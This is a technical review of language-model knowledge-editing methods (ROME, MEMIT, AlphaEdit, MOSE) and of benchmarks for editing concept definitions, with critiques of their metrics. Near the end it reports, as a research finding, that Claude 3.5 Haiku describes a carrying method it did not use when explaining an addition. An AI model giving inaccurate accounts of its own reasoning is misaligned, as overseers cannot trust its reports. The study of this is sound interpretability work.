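*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the ROME correction as a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank-one" means, so the correction adds a multiple of the same vector for every key. Under the musical definition from earlier, Victoria University Press should stop counting as a publisher and Boosey & Hawkes should still count as one. But the edited layer adds this vector to both in different amounts, which depend on how similar their keys are to the key for "publisher" and not directly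 on whether the company prints scores. If a model did sort the two correctly after such an edit, later layers would have to make the distinction.

### Fine-tuning, MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Fine-tuning, the simplest alternative to ROME, continues training the model on the new fact until it gives the new answer. For a single token, one step of gradient descent changes W by a multiple of gk*ᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. The layer's output for another key k then changes in proportion to k*ᵀk, as it would under ROME with C equal to the identity. The update doesn't discount directions that all keys share, which may be one reason why fine-tuning on a single fact damages so many others. This comparison is approximate because real fine-tuning involves many steps and tokens. A constrained version of fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move.

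MEND, from 2021, trains a second network to do the editing. From many examples, this network learns to convert the gradient for a new fact into a weight update that makes the edit and leaves other answers unchanged. In one example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After they made the edit with MEND, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. With ROME, the model still said Millikan worked in astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit.

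MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference: ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT counts any shortfall as one more error to minimise alongside the errors on old facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derive the update

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, and R holds the differences between the target values and the values the layer currently returns. C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys, multiplied by a weight λ. This weight, usually 15,000, sets how strongly the method protects old facts.

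When MEMIT inserts only one new fact, the edited fact receives s/(1 + s) of the requested change, where s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*, and another fact receives (k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k)/(1 + s). In the example with an identity matrix and a cosine of 0.6, the edited fact would get 50 per cent of the change and the other fact 30 per cent. Both changes are smaller than with ROME, but the ratio between them is still 0.6. Within one layer, MEMIT changes other facts in the same proportion to the edited fact as ROME does.

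Unlike ROME, MEMIT spreads the required change across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The first layer makes a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.0 per cent when ROME made the same edits one after another.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed *AlphaEdit* to remove the overlap altogether. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and finds the directions that these keys hardly use. A projection matrix P then restricts the correction to those directions. If ΔPK₀ = 0, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer returns the same values as before for every key in K₀.

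In practice, the keys in K₀ have some component in almost every direction, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01, which makes the protection approximate. For a single edit, another fact's share of the change, relative to the edited fact's, is k*ᵀPk / k*ᵀPk*. This ratio depends only on the parts of the two keys that lie in the free directions, and it can still be large if those parts are similar.

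The scores below come from tests by Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL and by Fang and colleagues on Llama 3 8B. "Paraphrases" is the percentage of reworded prompts for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. "Neighbours" is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer still has the higher probability, as it should.

| Method | Paraphrases, one edit | Neighbours, one edit | Paraphrases, 2,000 successive edits | Neighbours, 2,000 successive edits |
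|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.7 | 78.1 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.9 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| MEND | 65.4 | 37.9 | 61.2 | 45.4 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | not tested | not tested | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | not tested | not tested | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Both scores compare only two answers, so choosing at random would score about 50. After 2,000 successive edits with ROME or MEMIT, Llama 3's score on neighbouring facts was close to that. The damage builds up because every edit adds its own correction, and the small share of each correction that affects other facts accumulates. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's performance on neighbouring facts also declined steadily as edits were added, although MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME did.

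AlphaEdit does much better on this test, but its approach has a drawback for editing concepts. The formulas of all these methods treat every fact outside the edit as something to preserve, so they don't distinguish spillover from propagation. If the protected sample covers facts about publishers that should change with a new definition, AlphaEdit will tend to preserve those facts too. This could have contributed to Slocum and colleagues' finding that their model mostly failed to apply facts inserted with AlphaEdit in related tasks.

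### Predicting spillover before the edit

If spillover depends on overlap between keys, an editor should be able to predict it from the unedited model. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method, CLaRE. For each fact, CLaRE records the activation at the last token of the subject, in the last layer that causal tracing links to factual recall. That layer is usually about a third of the way through the model. The CLaRE score for two facts is the cosine between their activations.

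The researchers assembled 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. In each of three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B), they took 1,000 pairs of facts, edited one fact in each pair and used the other as a control. For the control, they measured how far all the model's output scores moved and how much the log-probability of the original answer changed. They repeated the test with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods.

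CLaRE ranked the pairs well. Its Spearman correlation with measured spillover was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. An older method, GradSim, scored between 0.31 and 0.69. GradSim compares the two facts' gradients across the whole model, so for Llama 3 it needs about 32 gigabytes per fact, whereas CLaRE needs 16 kilobytes.

Some correlation was expected from the algebra, because similar activations tend to produce similar keys, and the overlap between keys sets the share of the edit that a fact receives. The formula doesn't guarantee the result, since CLaRE ignores C and doesn't measure the keys themselves. The experiment adds evidence that later layers mostly preserve the ranking. The correlation also held for AlphaEdit, at 0.70 to 0.88, which suggests that its projection leaves a good deal of overlap in place.

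The correlations are probably high partly because of how the pairs were chosen. Baser and colleagues selected them to cover a wide range of spillover under AlphaEdit. In the full set of facts, most pairs have a cosine between 0.2 and 0.6, and the researchers found little spillover below about 0.7. A random sample would therefore consist largely of pairs with little spillover to rank, and the correlation would probably be lower. For Llama 3, the main results give correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the movement of the output scores, but a layer-by-layer analysis of what the paper describes as the same pairs gives 0.62 to 0.71, a difference that remains unexplained.

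A high score also doesn't mean that an edit will cause damage. When the researchers changed the capital of Denmark to London in GPT-2 XL, the fact about Sweden's capital had a cosine of 0.88 with the edited fact, yet the log-probability of "Stockholm" changed by only 0.07. Some of their other examples of minimal effects are less convincing. Changing Italy's official language to French shifted the log-probability of "Dutch" for the Dutch Republic by 2.12, which is a factor of about eight in probability if the logarithm is natural. The researchers describe the score as an indicator of risk and their evidence as correlational.

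To see which facts overlap in GPT-J, Baser and colleagues linked every pair of facts with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and looked for clusters. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88 per cent of its links joined facts about different subjects. The five facts with the most links in the whole collection were all about three film actors: Audrey Hepburn, Kate Winslet and Mark Wahlberg. This could mean that things of the same kind have similar activations, though the collection may just contain many actors.

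If instances of a category do overlap in this way, it could be partly because they share a stored concept, or just because people write about them in similar terms. In either case, an edit that moved one publisher to another category would tend to move other publishers too. That would be spillover, because the edit implies nothing about the other publishers.

Measured spillover also depends on how the prompts are worded. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) made edits with AlphaEdit and then tested prompts about other subjects. Some prompts reused the edit's wording with a different name, while others asked for the same facts in different words. The model's top answer changed for 56.6 per cent of the prompts with shared wording and 49.3 per cent of the reworded ones. The new answer from the edit, or from another edit of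 the same relation, appeared among the top 50 tokens about twice as often with shared wording (8.5 per cent against 4.3 per cent).

Shared wording therefore increases the damage to other facts, but most of the changes occurred without it. It may add to the damage because editors usually optimise v* against a single phrasing, so the new value has the most effect when the same phrasing follows another name. After an edit to "the definition of publisher is", testing with "the definition of printer is" might then exaggerate the damage to "printer". A differently worded question, such as what people mean by a printer, would help check for this.

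### What the usual locality tests miss

"Locality", or "specificity", is how well an edit leaves other facts unchanged. A common test checks whether the model still rates its old answer about a neighbouring fact as more likely than the edit's new answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give the example of an edit that moves Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The test question is about Mike, who also works in Illinois, and the test compares only these two institutes, so the edited model can pass even if it now places Mike at a third university.

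Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch, and varied λ, the weight given to protecting old facts, by a factor of 10,000. They compared the usual score with the percentage of unrelated prompts for which the model's most likely next token stayed the same.

| λ | Still prefers the old answer to the new one (%) | Most likely next token unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
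| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 |

At the standard setting, the usual score was less than two points below the unedited model's, even though the most likely next token had changed for almost a quarter of the prompts. AlphaEdit looked about as safe as MEMIT on the usual score (87.2 against 87.7), but it kept the same next token for only 71.2 per cent of prompts. The gap was wider on a second dataset, where AlphaEdit kept the same next token for 32.6 per cent of prompts and MEMIT for 46.0 per cent.

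Another common test compares the model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset. This test has a more basic flaw, because the model often didn't give the reference answer even before the edit. On the second dataset, the unedited Llama 3 matched the reference on only about a third of the questions.

Liu and colleagues' measure has the opposite weakness. It checks only the next token after the prompt, so a model that now begins its answer with "The" counts as changed even if it goes on to name the same institute. The true rate of damaged facts probably lies between the two columns. Still, small losses on the older tests are poor evidence that an edit left other facts unchanged. Tests of categories can miss changes too. If a model still accepted Boosey & Hawkes as a publisher after an edit, but its confidence had fallen from near certainty to just over half, a count of accepted instances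 would show no difference.

### Whether an edit overwrites the old fact

Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress old knowledge rather than overwrite it. Their main evidence is the mask described earlier, which switches off a tenth of the edited layer in GPT-2 XL. With the mask applied, the model again rates the original answer as more likely than the new one for 82 per cent of unseen ROME edits.

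The mask was trained on 3,000 edits to make the old answer more likely than the new one, while switching off few weights and keeping the model's output close to that of the unedited model. On edits to facts it had not seen in training, the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model in 77 per cent of cases, which is a stricter requirement than preferring the old answer to the new one. The mask also reversed 77 per cent of edits for ten kinds of relation that were absent from its training, though only 59 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Because the mask is a single pattern of zeros for all edits and had never seen the tested facts, the old answers must have come from information still in the model.

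ROME's constraint is W′k* = v*, so for the edited key the layer returns the new value instead of the old one. The edit overwrites the old value in that layer and leaves the weights of all other layers unchanged. The experiments of Hochman and colleagues suggest that models can often reach the same fact by more than one path, so the old answer could come from layers the edit never touched. The mask result fits this explanation well. If it is right, the edit suppresses the old answer in the model as a whole, though it may still be accurate to say that the old value was overwritten in the edited layer.

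Based on measurements of what each layer adds to the answer, Holmov and colleagues propose that the edit produces an exaggerated signal that draws too much attention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it usually did to an original fact, and attention in later layers then added much more than usual. Both effects shrank with the mask on. The exaggerated signal is well documented for GPT-2 XL, where the edited answer had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for original facts before editing. But removing the signal would reduce attention to it whether that attention was essential or just a consequence. Distinguishing these possibilities would require leaving the edited layer alone and holding the later attention at its normal level.

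In another experiment, they kept the mask on while making new edits with ROME, and the success rate fell from 98 per cent to 38 per cent. They take this to mean that the masked weights are necessary for editing, but more than a third of edits still succeeded, so "important" would be more accurate. Some drop was also likely because training had selected these weights for how well removing them counteracts ROME. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from damaging the layer in general.

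Cruder methods can also undo the edits. Zeroing the 30 per cent of weights that ROME changed most reversed over 90 per cent of edits. The trained mask removes far fewer weights, and ROME had made large changes to only 18 per cent of those. This is good evidence that edits to different facts overlap in storage, depending on some of the same weights. It doesn't show that facts the model learned in training are stored the same way, because one algorithm made all the edits.

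Holmov and colleagues suggest that edits fail to propagate because they only suppress the old knowledge, which related answers continue to rely on. The ROME formula offers a simpler explanation for many cases. An edit at one subject's key changes other facts only to the extent that their keys overlap with that key. A fact that follows logically from the edit may have no such overlap, in which case it would stay the same even if the edit had completely erased the old answer.

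An experimenter could use the formula to tell these explanations apart. Before changing the definition of "publisher", they could calculate the share that each instance's key should receive. Suppose the instances that no longer fit the definition then changed by more than expected from their shares, while music publishers with similar shares did not change. Overlap between keys could not explain that difference, so the later layers would have to be applying the new definition.

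## Changing the definition of a concept

ConceptEdit, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, was the first benchmark for edits that change what a category means. Earlier benchmarks tested edits to facts about particular things, such as where a landmark stands. The researchers edit a model to give a category a new definition, then ask it whether something that used to belong to the category still does.

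### Swapping definitions

The categories come from DBpedia, a public database that sorts people, places and things into a tree of classes. Wang and colleagues kept the 452 classes that had instances, collected 8,767 instances for them, and took short definitions from Wikidata, another public database. Each edit replaces one concept's definition with another's. The benchmark has 22 top-level classes, and in the first version of each edit, both concepts belong to the same one. For example, "military person" is given the definition of "jockey", "someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing". In the second version, the new definition comes from a different top-level class, so "military person" is defined as a "place of any size, in which people live".

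After such a swap, almost no old instance should still belong to the category, whereas Boosey & Hawkes should still count as a "publisher" under the musical definition. This makes scoring easy, but it also means that an edit that removed members at random would score well.

Wang and colleagues made one edit at a time, restored the model after each, and computed five scores.

| Score | What it measures |
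|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the model predicts the right next token of the new definition after "The definition of [concept] is" |
| Generalization | The same for 20 rewordings of the prompt |
| Locality | How often the model's predictions for the definition of another, randomly chosen concept stay the same |
| Instance Change | The share of instances the model accepted as members before the edit, minus the share it accepts afterwards |
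| Concept Consistency | Whether GPT-4 judges the definition that the edited model writes to be closer to the new one (1), closer to the old one (−1) or neither (0) |

Reliability can overstate how well an edit worked. For each token, the model is given the correct beginning of the new definition and has to predict only the next token, so an early mistake does not affect later predictions. A failed edit can also get some tokens right by chance. In one later example, ROME was supposed to redefine "cyclist" as a set of television episodes. The edited model still described a cyclist as a person who rides a bicycle, yet it scored 37.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues added Concept Consistency for this reason.

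For Instance Change, the model answers the question "Whether [instance] belongs to category [concept]?" after two worked examples. One example lists the Italian firm FrancoAngeli as belonging to the category "publisher". So when the edited concept is "publisher", the prompt includes a member under the old definition just before the question about another, which works against the edit.

The test also appears to have used only one instance per concept, although the benchmark has about 19 for each. Every published Instance Change score is a whole number of 452nds. For example, 0.66 per cent is three instances out of 452, and 32.74 per cent is 148. One instance per concept is enough for a fair average across concepts, but not for showing whether an edit to "publisher" would remove all the publishers or just the one in the test.

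### New definitions with the old members

These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat when both concepts came from the same top-level class. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.00 | 89.60 | 84.53 | 0.66 |
| ROME | 92.46 | 70.92 | 92.75 | 32.74 |
| MEMIT | 91.18 | 78.47 | 89.89 | 30.75 |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.20 | 87.38 | 76.92 | 3.76 |

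Fine-tuning was the best method for changing definitions. GPT-4 judged 366 of the fine-tuned model's definitions to be closer to the new meaning and 71 closer to the old one. Yet the model still classified almost all instances as it had before. With Mistral-7B, fine-tuning reached 100 per cent Reliability but an Instance Change of zero. Such a model would define a military person as someone who rides racehorses, but still classify an American general as a military person.

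This result would be expected if LLaMA-2 stored concepts separately from facts about their instances, but ROME's score of 33 per cent on the same model makes that explanation less certain. If storage determined the outcome, two methods that both install the definition should have similar effects on the concept's instances. The gap probably has more to do with where each method makes its change. ROME makes its change at the concept's name, which appears in the membership question. Fine-tuning adjusts a layer until the model predicts each word of the new definition from the words before it, so a large part of its change probably depends on words that aren't in the membership question.

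By the same reasoning, ROME's 33 per cent does not necessarily mean that the model applied the new definition to a third of the instances. A general disturbance at the concept's name could also change these answers, and it would be fairly local, which fits ROME's high Locality score. Damage across many concepts more likely explains some of the other results. For example, fine-tuning produced the highest Instance Change on GPT-J (19.25 per cent), but with a Locality of only 57.86 per cent.

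The distance between the two concepts made little difference to these scores, except that Concept Consistency was noticeably better when both concepts belonged to the same top-level class. When the new definition came from a different top-level class, ROME's Instance Change on LLaMA-2 was 34.51 per cent.

### Whether new members are let in

Instance Change measures whether a model removes old members from a category. *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether the model adds new ones. One edit redefines "island" as an "athlete who plays American football". If the model has adopted this definition, it should reject Saba Island as an island and accept Adam Bisnowaty, a football player. Portability is the share of these new members that the model accepts.

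RelEdit introduces three more scores. Instance Locality is the share of answers about unrelated memberships that stay the same. Alignment Belong measures whether the model now places the concept in the superclass that fits its new definition. Alignment Compare measures whether the model now places the concept in the same superclass as the concept whose definition replaced its own. It applies only to swaps between concepts in different superclasses.

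Some superclass questions are strange. DBpedia files people under animals and animals under species, so the correct answer to "Whether island belongs to superclass species?" after the football edit is yes. A model that had fully adopted the new definition might reasonably answer no, because an athlete is not a species.

A more serious problem with the new scores is that a model answering yes to every question would get full marks on all four, because only Instance Change requires a no. GPT2-XL edited with MEND comes close to this, with 98.23 per cent on Portability, 98.67 on Instance Locality and 93.81 on Alignment Belong, but 0.22 on Instance Change. GPT2-XL also scored higher on Portability than LLaMA-2-7B, a model more than four times its size, with every editing method, although Niu and colleagues conclude that larger models handle these questions better.

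### Telling a redefinition from a habit of saying yes

The two membership scores are more informative when combined. Neither paper makes this calculation, so the results below are an addition to the published figures:

combined score = Instance Change + Portability − 100

In RelEdit, Instance Change is the percentage of old instances that the model rejects after the edit. The combined score is therefore the percentage of new instances it accepts minus the percentage of old instances it accepts. A perfect redefinition scores 100, because the model rejects every old instance and accepts every new one. An edit that has no effect scores −100. A model that doesn't distinguish the two groups scores about 0, whether it accepts everything, rejects everything or answers at random.

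These are some of the results for swaps within a superclass:

| Model | Method | Instance Change | Portability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | MEND | 0.22 | 98.23 | −2 |
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 23.23 | 75.22 | −2 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 31.64 | 17.92 | −50 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Fine-tuning | 15.93 | 11.06 | −73 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | MEND | 14.38 | 11.50 | −74 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | ROME | 40.71 | 19.47 | −40 |
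| Mistral-7B | ROME | 10.62 | 78.32 | −11 |

The two rows for GPT2-XL show why Instance Change can mislead. ROME does far better than MEND on that score, but the model edited with ROME was 23 points less likely to accept either an old instance or a new one. ROME made the model answer "no" more often without making it any better at telling football players from islands.

LLaMA-2 distinguishes the old instances from the new ones, but mostly by the old definition. After an edit with ROME, it still accepted 59 per cent of the old instances and only 19 per cent of the new ones, a score of −40. The model scored lower with fine-tuning (−73) and MEND (−74), but most of the improvement with ROME came from rejecting old instances. With ROME, the model rejected about 26 percentage points more of the old instances than with MEND, and accepted only 8 points more of the new ones.

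Even that improvement could occur without the model using the new definition. If an edit left half of a model's membership answers unchanged and made the rest independent of the instance, the combined score would rise halfway from its starting value to zero. Only a score above zero shows that the model accepts new members more readily than old ones. No weight edit in RelEdit scored above 2.5 on any model, in either version of the test.

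### What the unedited models answered

A fair comparison needs the unedited model's answers, which neither paper lists for these tests. For old instances, however, readers can recover some of this information by comparing the two papers. ConceptEdit subtracts the share of instances the model accepts after the edit from the share it accepted before. RelEdit subtracts the share accepted after the edit from 100 per cent, as if the unedited model had accepted every instance. If both papers used the same questions and edits, the difference between their scores is the share of instances the unedited model rejected.

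| GPT-J, swaps within a superclass | RelEdit | ConceptEdit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 32.74 | 14.16 | 18.58 |
| MEMIT | 31.64 | 13.05 | 18.59 |
| New definition in the prompt | 0.44 | −18.14 | 18.58 |

The differences agree to within rounding, and the swaps across superclasses give the same figure. Unedited GPT-J evidently did not assign 84 of the 452 test instances to their concepts. These instances therefore make up more than half of ROME's Instance Change on GPT-J in RelEdit. For GPT2-XL, the scores for ROME and for the prompt imply that the unedited model left out one instance, the same number as after editing with MEND. MEND's edits reached 90 per cent Reliability on the new definitions but apparently did not change which instances GPT2-XL assigned to the concepts.

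The same subtraction doesn't work for LLaMA-2, because the differences vary from method to method. This may be because Wang and colleagues used the chat version of the model, while Niu and colleagues list LLaMA-2-7B without that label. The results also differ because the two papers use "fine-tuning" for different methods. The version in ConceptEdit learned the new definitions perfectly, whereas the one in RelEdit limits how much the weights can change, and its Reliability on LLaMA-2 was only 47 per cent. RelEdit's higher Instance Change, 15.93 per cent against 0.66, therefore doesn't show that its edit was better. Some of those instances were probably outside the category before the edit.

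ConceptEdit didn't measure Portability, so no such comparison is possible for it. GPT2-XL may have accepted football players as islands before the edit. If so, its combined score would have been near zero before the edit as well as after.

### Stating the new definition in the prompt

An in-context edit doesn't require choosing which weights to change. ConceptEdit does this by putting a line such as "Definition of military person: someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing" before the question. If models used a definition to determine which instances belong to a concept, and weight edits had failed only because they changed the wrong weights, this should have helped a great deal.

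Putting the new definition in the prompt helped only in part. In RelEdit, LLaMA-2-7B then accepted 38.50 per cent of the new instances, about twice as many as after an edit with ROME. But it rejected only 6.86 per cent of the old ones, so its combined score was −55. The model seems to have widened the category more than it replaced it. GPT-J even accepted old instances that it had rejected without the definition, which is why ConceptEdit reports a negative Instance Change for it.

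Widening the category is an understandable response, since someone who reads that "military person" means a jockey, and is then asked about a general, could assume that the term has gained a second meaning. RelEdit leaves out words with several meanings, but swapping a word's definition can give it a second meaning. The prompt doesn't tell the model to give up the old meaning, so some of these failures may come from an unclear instruction.

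Larger models were not consistently better. LLaMA-2-13B scored −50, against −55 for the 7B model, but Baichuan2-13B had a lower combined score than its 7B version, at −35 against −22. The larger Baichuan2 model rejected more old instances (34.29 per cent against 4.87) but accepted far fewer new ones (30.97 per cent against 72.79).

Niu and colleagues tried to improve on the simple prompt with MICE, which keeps the edited definitions in an external memory. To answer the question "Whether Gender belong to the category Psychology?", the model first identifies the concepts involved and drafts a definition of each. A retrieval program then looks up the closest edited concept in the memory. If the draft contradicts the stored definition, the stored definition replaces it. The model then answers the question using the corrected definitions.

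MICE had the best combined score in most of the tests, and no other method scored clearly above zero. Within a superclass, MICE scored 15 on both GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and across superclasses it scored 15 and 11. It scored about 2 on Mistral-7B and −36 on LLaMA-2-7B. On this measure, MICE did best with the two oldest models, although Niu and colleagues say it works particularly well with strong ones. It also had side effects on GPT2-XL, which kept its original answer to 65 per cent of the unrelated membership questions with MICE, compared with 87 per cent after ROME.

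The comparison with other methods is also uncertain. With one question per concept, each membership score in RelEdit should be a multiple of 1/452. Most of the scores for MICE are not, though all the others are. Niu and colleagues must have tested MICE on a different number of questions or averaged its scores differently.

These results make a low Instance Change weaker evidence of separate storage. The models often failed to apply a definition even when it was in the prompt and no weights had changed. They may have relied on separately stored facts about which instances belong to the concept, or they may have been poor at reasoning from an unusual definition. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) cites both benchmarks as reasons to distinguish installing a description from using it in judgements and from revising related knowledge. The prompt results support the distinction between having a description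 available and using it.

In another RelEdit experiment, Niu and colleagues had a model guess the name that matched the new definition and list some instances of that concept. They then used MEMIT to insert the definition into LLaMA-2-7B along with several facts about which instances belong to the concept. Instance Change and Portability both rose, especially for swaps across superclasses, and Alignment Compare fell slightly. This is a practical way to improve an edit, but it teaches the memberships individually, which editing the concept was supposed to make unnecessary.

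### Many edits and newer editors

ConceptEdit and RelEdit restored the model after every edit. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) left the edits in place. It used ROME to change up to 200 definitions in LLaMA-2-7B, then tested all of them. It also tested PRUNE, a method it introduced to limit the damage from accumulated edits.

PRUNE is based on the condition number of the edited matrix, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. As edits accumulate, the largest singular value grows while the smallest hardly changes, and Ma and colleagues argue that each further edit can then disturb old associations more. PRUNE computes the singular values of the sum of all the edits and shrinks any that exceed the largest singular value of the original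 matrix.

| Edits | Method | New definition recalled | Locality | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ROME | 49.15 | 35.68 | 25 |
| 20 | ROME with PRUNE | 75.66 | 71.70 | 25 |
| 50 | ROME | 55.42 | 19.94 | 12 |
| 50 | ROME with PRUNE | 56.51 | 73.16 | 8 |
| 200 | ROME | 10.14 | 5.31 | −8.99 |
| 200 | ROME with PRUNE | 35.82 | 46.65 | 32 |

Without PRUNE, Locality had already fallen to 36 per cent after 20 edits. ROME's factual edits had fairly small effects on LLaMA-2's general abilities up to about 50 edits, and performance was still relatively high after 100. But after 100 concept edits, the model performed very poorly on both the new definitions and general tasks.

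Ma and colleagues conclude that conceptual knowledge is more abstract and therefore harder to edit. A simpler possible reason is that definitions are longer. Those in ConceptEdit average about 13 tokens, whereas most answers in ZsRE, one of the paper's factual datasets, have fewer than 10. An edit to produce a longer text may need a larger change to the weights. Comparing definitions with facts of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

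The results with PRUNE provide more evidence that Instance Change can come from damage. As the number of edits rose from 50 to 200, the model recalled fewer of the new definitions and its Locality fell, yet Instance Change rose from 8 to 32 per cent. If the model had been removing instances from their categories because it was applying the new definitions, Instance Change should have fallen as it forgot those definitions. The sample is small, however, since 8 per cent of 50 is only four instances.

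More recent editing methods can retain far more definitions. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 successive edits to newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their method, MOSE, multiplies the original weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding a correction to it. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so the edited matrix keeps its original condition number. MOSE chooses the orthogonal matrix that best produces the new values while preserving a sample of the old ones.

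The table gives the Reliability of three editors on Llama 3 8B after all 4,000 edits. The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements.

| Method | Facts | Definitions within a superclass | Definitions across superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.18 | 81.45 | 70.12 |
| MOSE | 98.87 | 96.98 | 78.59 |

Concepts are still harder to edit than facts, but how much harder depends on which definition replaces the original. MOSE lost less than two points when the new definition came from the same superclass and about 20 when it came from a different one. The length of the definitions is unlikely to explain this difference, because both kinds of swap use the same set of definitions. In Wang and colleagues' single edits, the distance between the concepts hardly affected Reliability, so distance may matter mainly when a model has to retain many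 edits.

ConceptEdit has only 452 concepts, so a run of 4,000 edits must have repeated concepts many times or used additional ones. If the same edits recurred, the model had several chances to learn each definition. Xu and colleagues measured only Reliability, Generalization and Locality, so their results show that newer editors can make a model retain a swapped definition, but not whether the model then reclassifies any instances.

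### Whether the gap existed before the edit

Editing might create the gap between defining a category and recognising its members, for example by changing one route to an answer but not another. It might also expose a gap that was already there. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in unedited models.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work because a person who can define a concept such as a haiku can nearly always recognise an example, so a correct definition is good evidence of wider understanding. This holds only because people misunderstand haikus in a limited number of ways. A model might define a haiku perfectly and then make mistakes that no person would. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

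Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then judged whether examples were instances of the concepts they had defined correctly. Their average failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where guessing would score 1. Since guessing gives the wrong answer half the time, the models were wrong on a little over a quarter of these questions.

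Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether success on a few examples predicted success on others. For concepts that a model had defined correctly and whose examples it had classified correctly in several cases, they calculated how often it would get ten more right. Requiring more correct answers at the start raised that rate only modestly. This is a reason not to infer much about any single concept from one test instance in ConceptEdit.

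The failures could come from a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or from using different ideas on different occasions. To distinguish these causes, the researchers asked a model to produce an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then asked it in a new conversation whether the example was an instance. GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.64, again on a scale where 1 means guessing, and the average across nine models was 0.22. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that the two words do not rhyme.

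Some of this mismatch between defining and classifying occurs without any edit, but the concepts differ from those in ConceptEdit. Deciding whether a Reddit post shows the sunk-cost fallacy is harder than deciding whether a firm is a publisher, and experts can disagree about it. The editing researchers also tried to filter out instances that a model did not already recognise. On the remaining questions, most of the unedited models could both define the category and classify its members, and the edit then changed only how they defined it. This could happen if the two abilities were learned separately, or if they relied on a shared concept and the edit changed only the words the model uses to define it.

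Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, object to the word "Potemkin" because they think a model that explains a rhyme scheme and recognises its own mistake has more than a facade of understanding. They suggest that explaining, applying and checking may depend on different circuits, meaning groups of components that work together on a task, and call this kind of understanding "polyphonic". In one of their examples, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the one.

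They also point out that a wrong answer doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. The right circuit could be missing or inactive, it could be working from a distorted version of the problem, or other circuits could have outweighed it. Researchers have found the last of these in reasoning about syllogisms, where a circuit that correctly processes logical form can be outweighed by others that respond to whether the statements sound true. Something similar might happen when LLaMA-2 has a new definition of "military person" in its prompt. The model could infer that a general no longer qualifies but still answer that a general does, because the old association is stronger.

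This account fits the editing results well, but Queloz and Beckmann have no direct evidence about how models define and classify categories. Their mechanistic examples come from arithmetic, medical diagnosis and other tasks. Even finding separate circuits for defining publishers and recognising them would not show how the concept is stored, because both circuits could use the same stored information.

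The two most consistent models in Mancoridis and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o3-mini (0.03) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.04), both reason in text before they answer. R1 was still often inaccurate, with a failure rate of 0.47 in classifying examples. But a model of this kind could do well on Instance Change by writing down the new definition and checking each instance against it. The definition would then affect the model's answers about the instances through that text, even if the weights stored the two separately.

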